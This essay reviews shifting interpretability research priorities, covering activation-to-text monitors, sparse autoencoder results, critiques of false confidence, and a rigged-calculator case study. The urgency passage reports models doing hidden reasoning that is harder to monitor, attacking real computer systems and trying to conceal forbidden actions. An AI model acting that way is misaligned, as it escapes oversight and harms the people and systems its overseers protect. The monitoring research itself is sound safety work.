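In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how networks work. The team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text looks more achievable. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools on its deployed models, but Lindsey cautions that they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

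Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe their move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress.

Urgency is a large part of Lindsey's case. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. The benchmark results also support the change. Sparse autoencoders, which were central to the older programme, did no better than plain coordinates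 at locating variables and did not reliably help auditors find the planted aim.

Cammarata's work on neurons, by contrast, offers a possible reason to keep trying to understand mechanisms. If researchers mistook ordinary, fixable problems for superposition, sparse autoencoders may have failed because they addressed the wrong problem, and their poor record would not show that the aim is out of reach. Cammarata now thinks the outlook for understanding mechanisms may be far better than feared, and proposes studying networks' own neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale. But Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the work has not yet produced an audit result comparable to the text tool's.

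Šekrst and Geld raise another objection, that the score used to train a text tool does not independently check its explanations. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers tested their explanation by changing the model and observing its answer, so the test did not depend on the explanation being right. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that the tool reveals a model's "true thoughts" will treat its output as testimony and the lack of an incriminating sentence as proof of innocence. Barez and colleagues likewise list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability for AI safety.

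How much this matters depends on the use. A monitor that selects transcripts for people to read can be useful despite some false descriptions if it catches enough real problems. Its makers can measure this by planting problems and counting how many it finds, without knowing how the model works. The computation required is a more practical obstacle. The tool that Anthropic released in May 2026 generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it impractical to run on every token of transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

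Investigating why a model misbehaved is harder, because it requires knowing what drove the output. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator to return 492. Claude Opus 4.6 used it but reported the correct answer, 491. The text tool's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and ignored the calculator. The researchers tested this hypothesis with an attribution graph, a method from the older research on mechanisms. The graph showed that the model drew on both numbers when it answered, but more strongly on its own.
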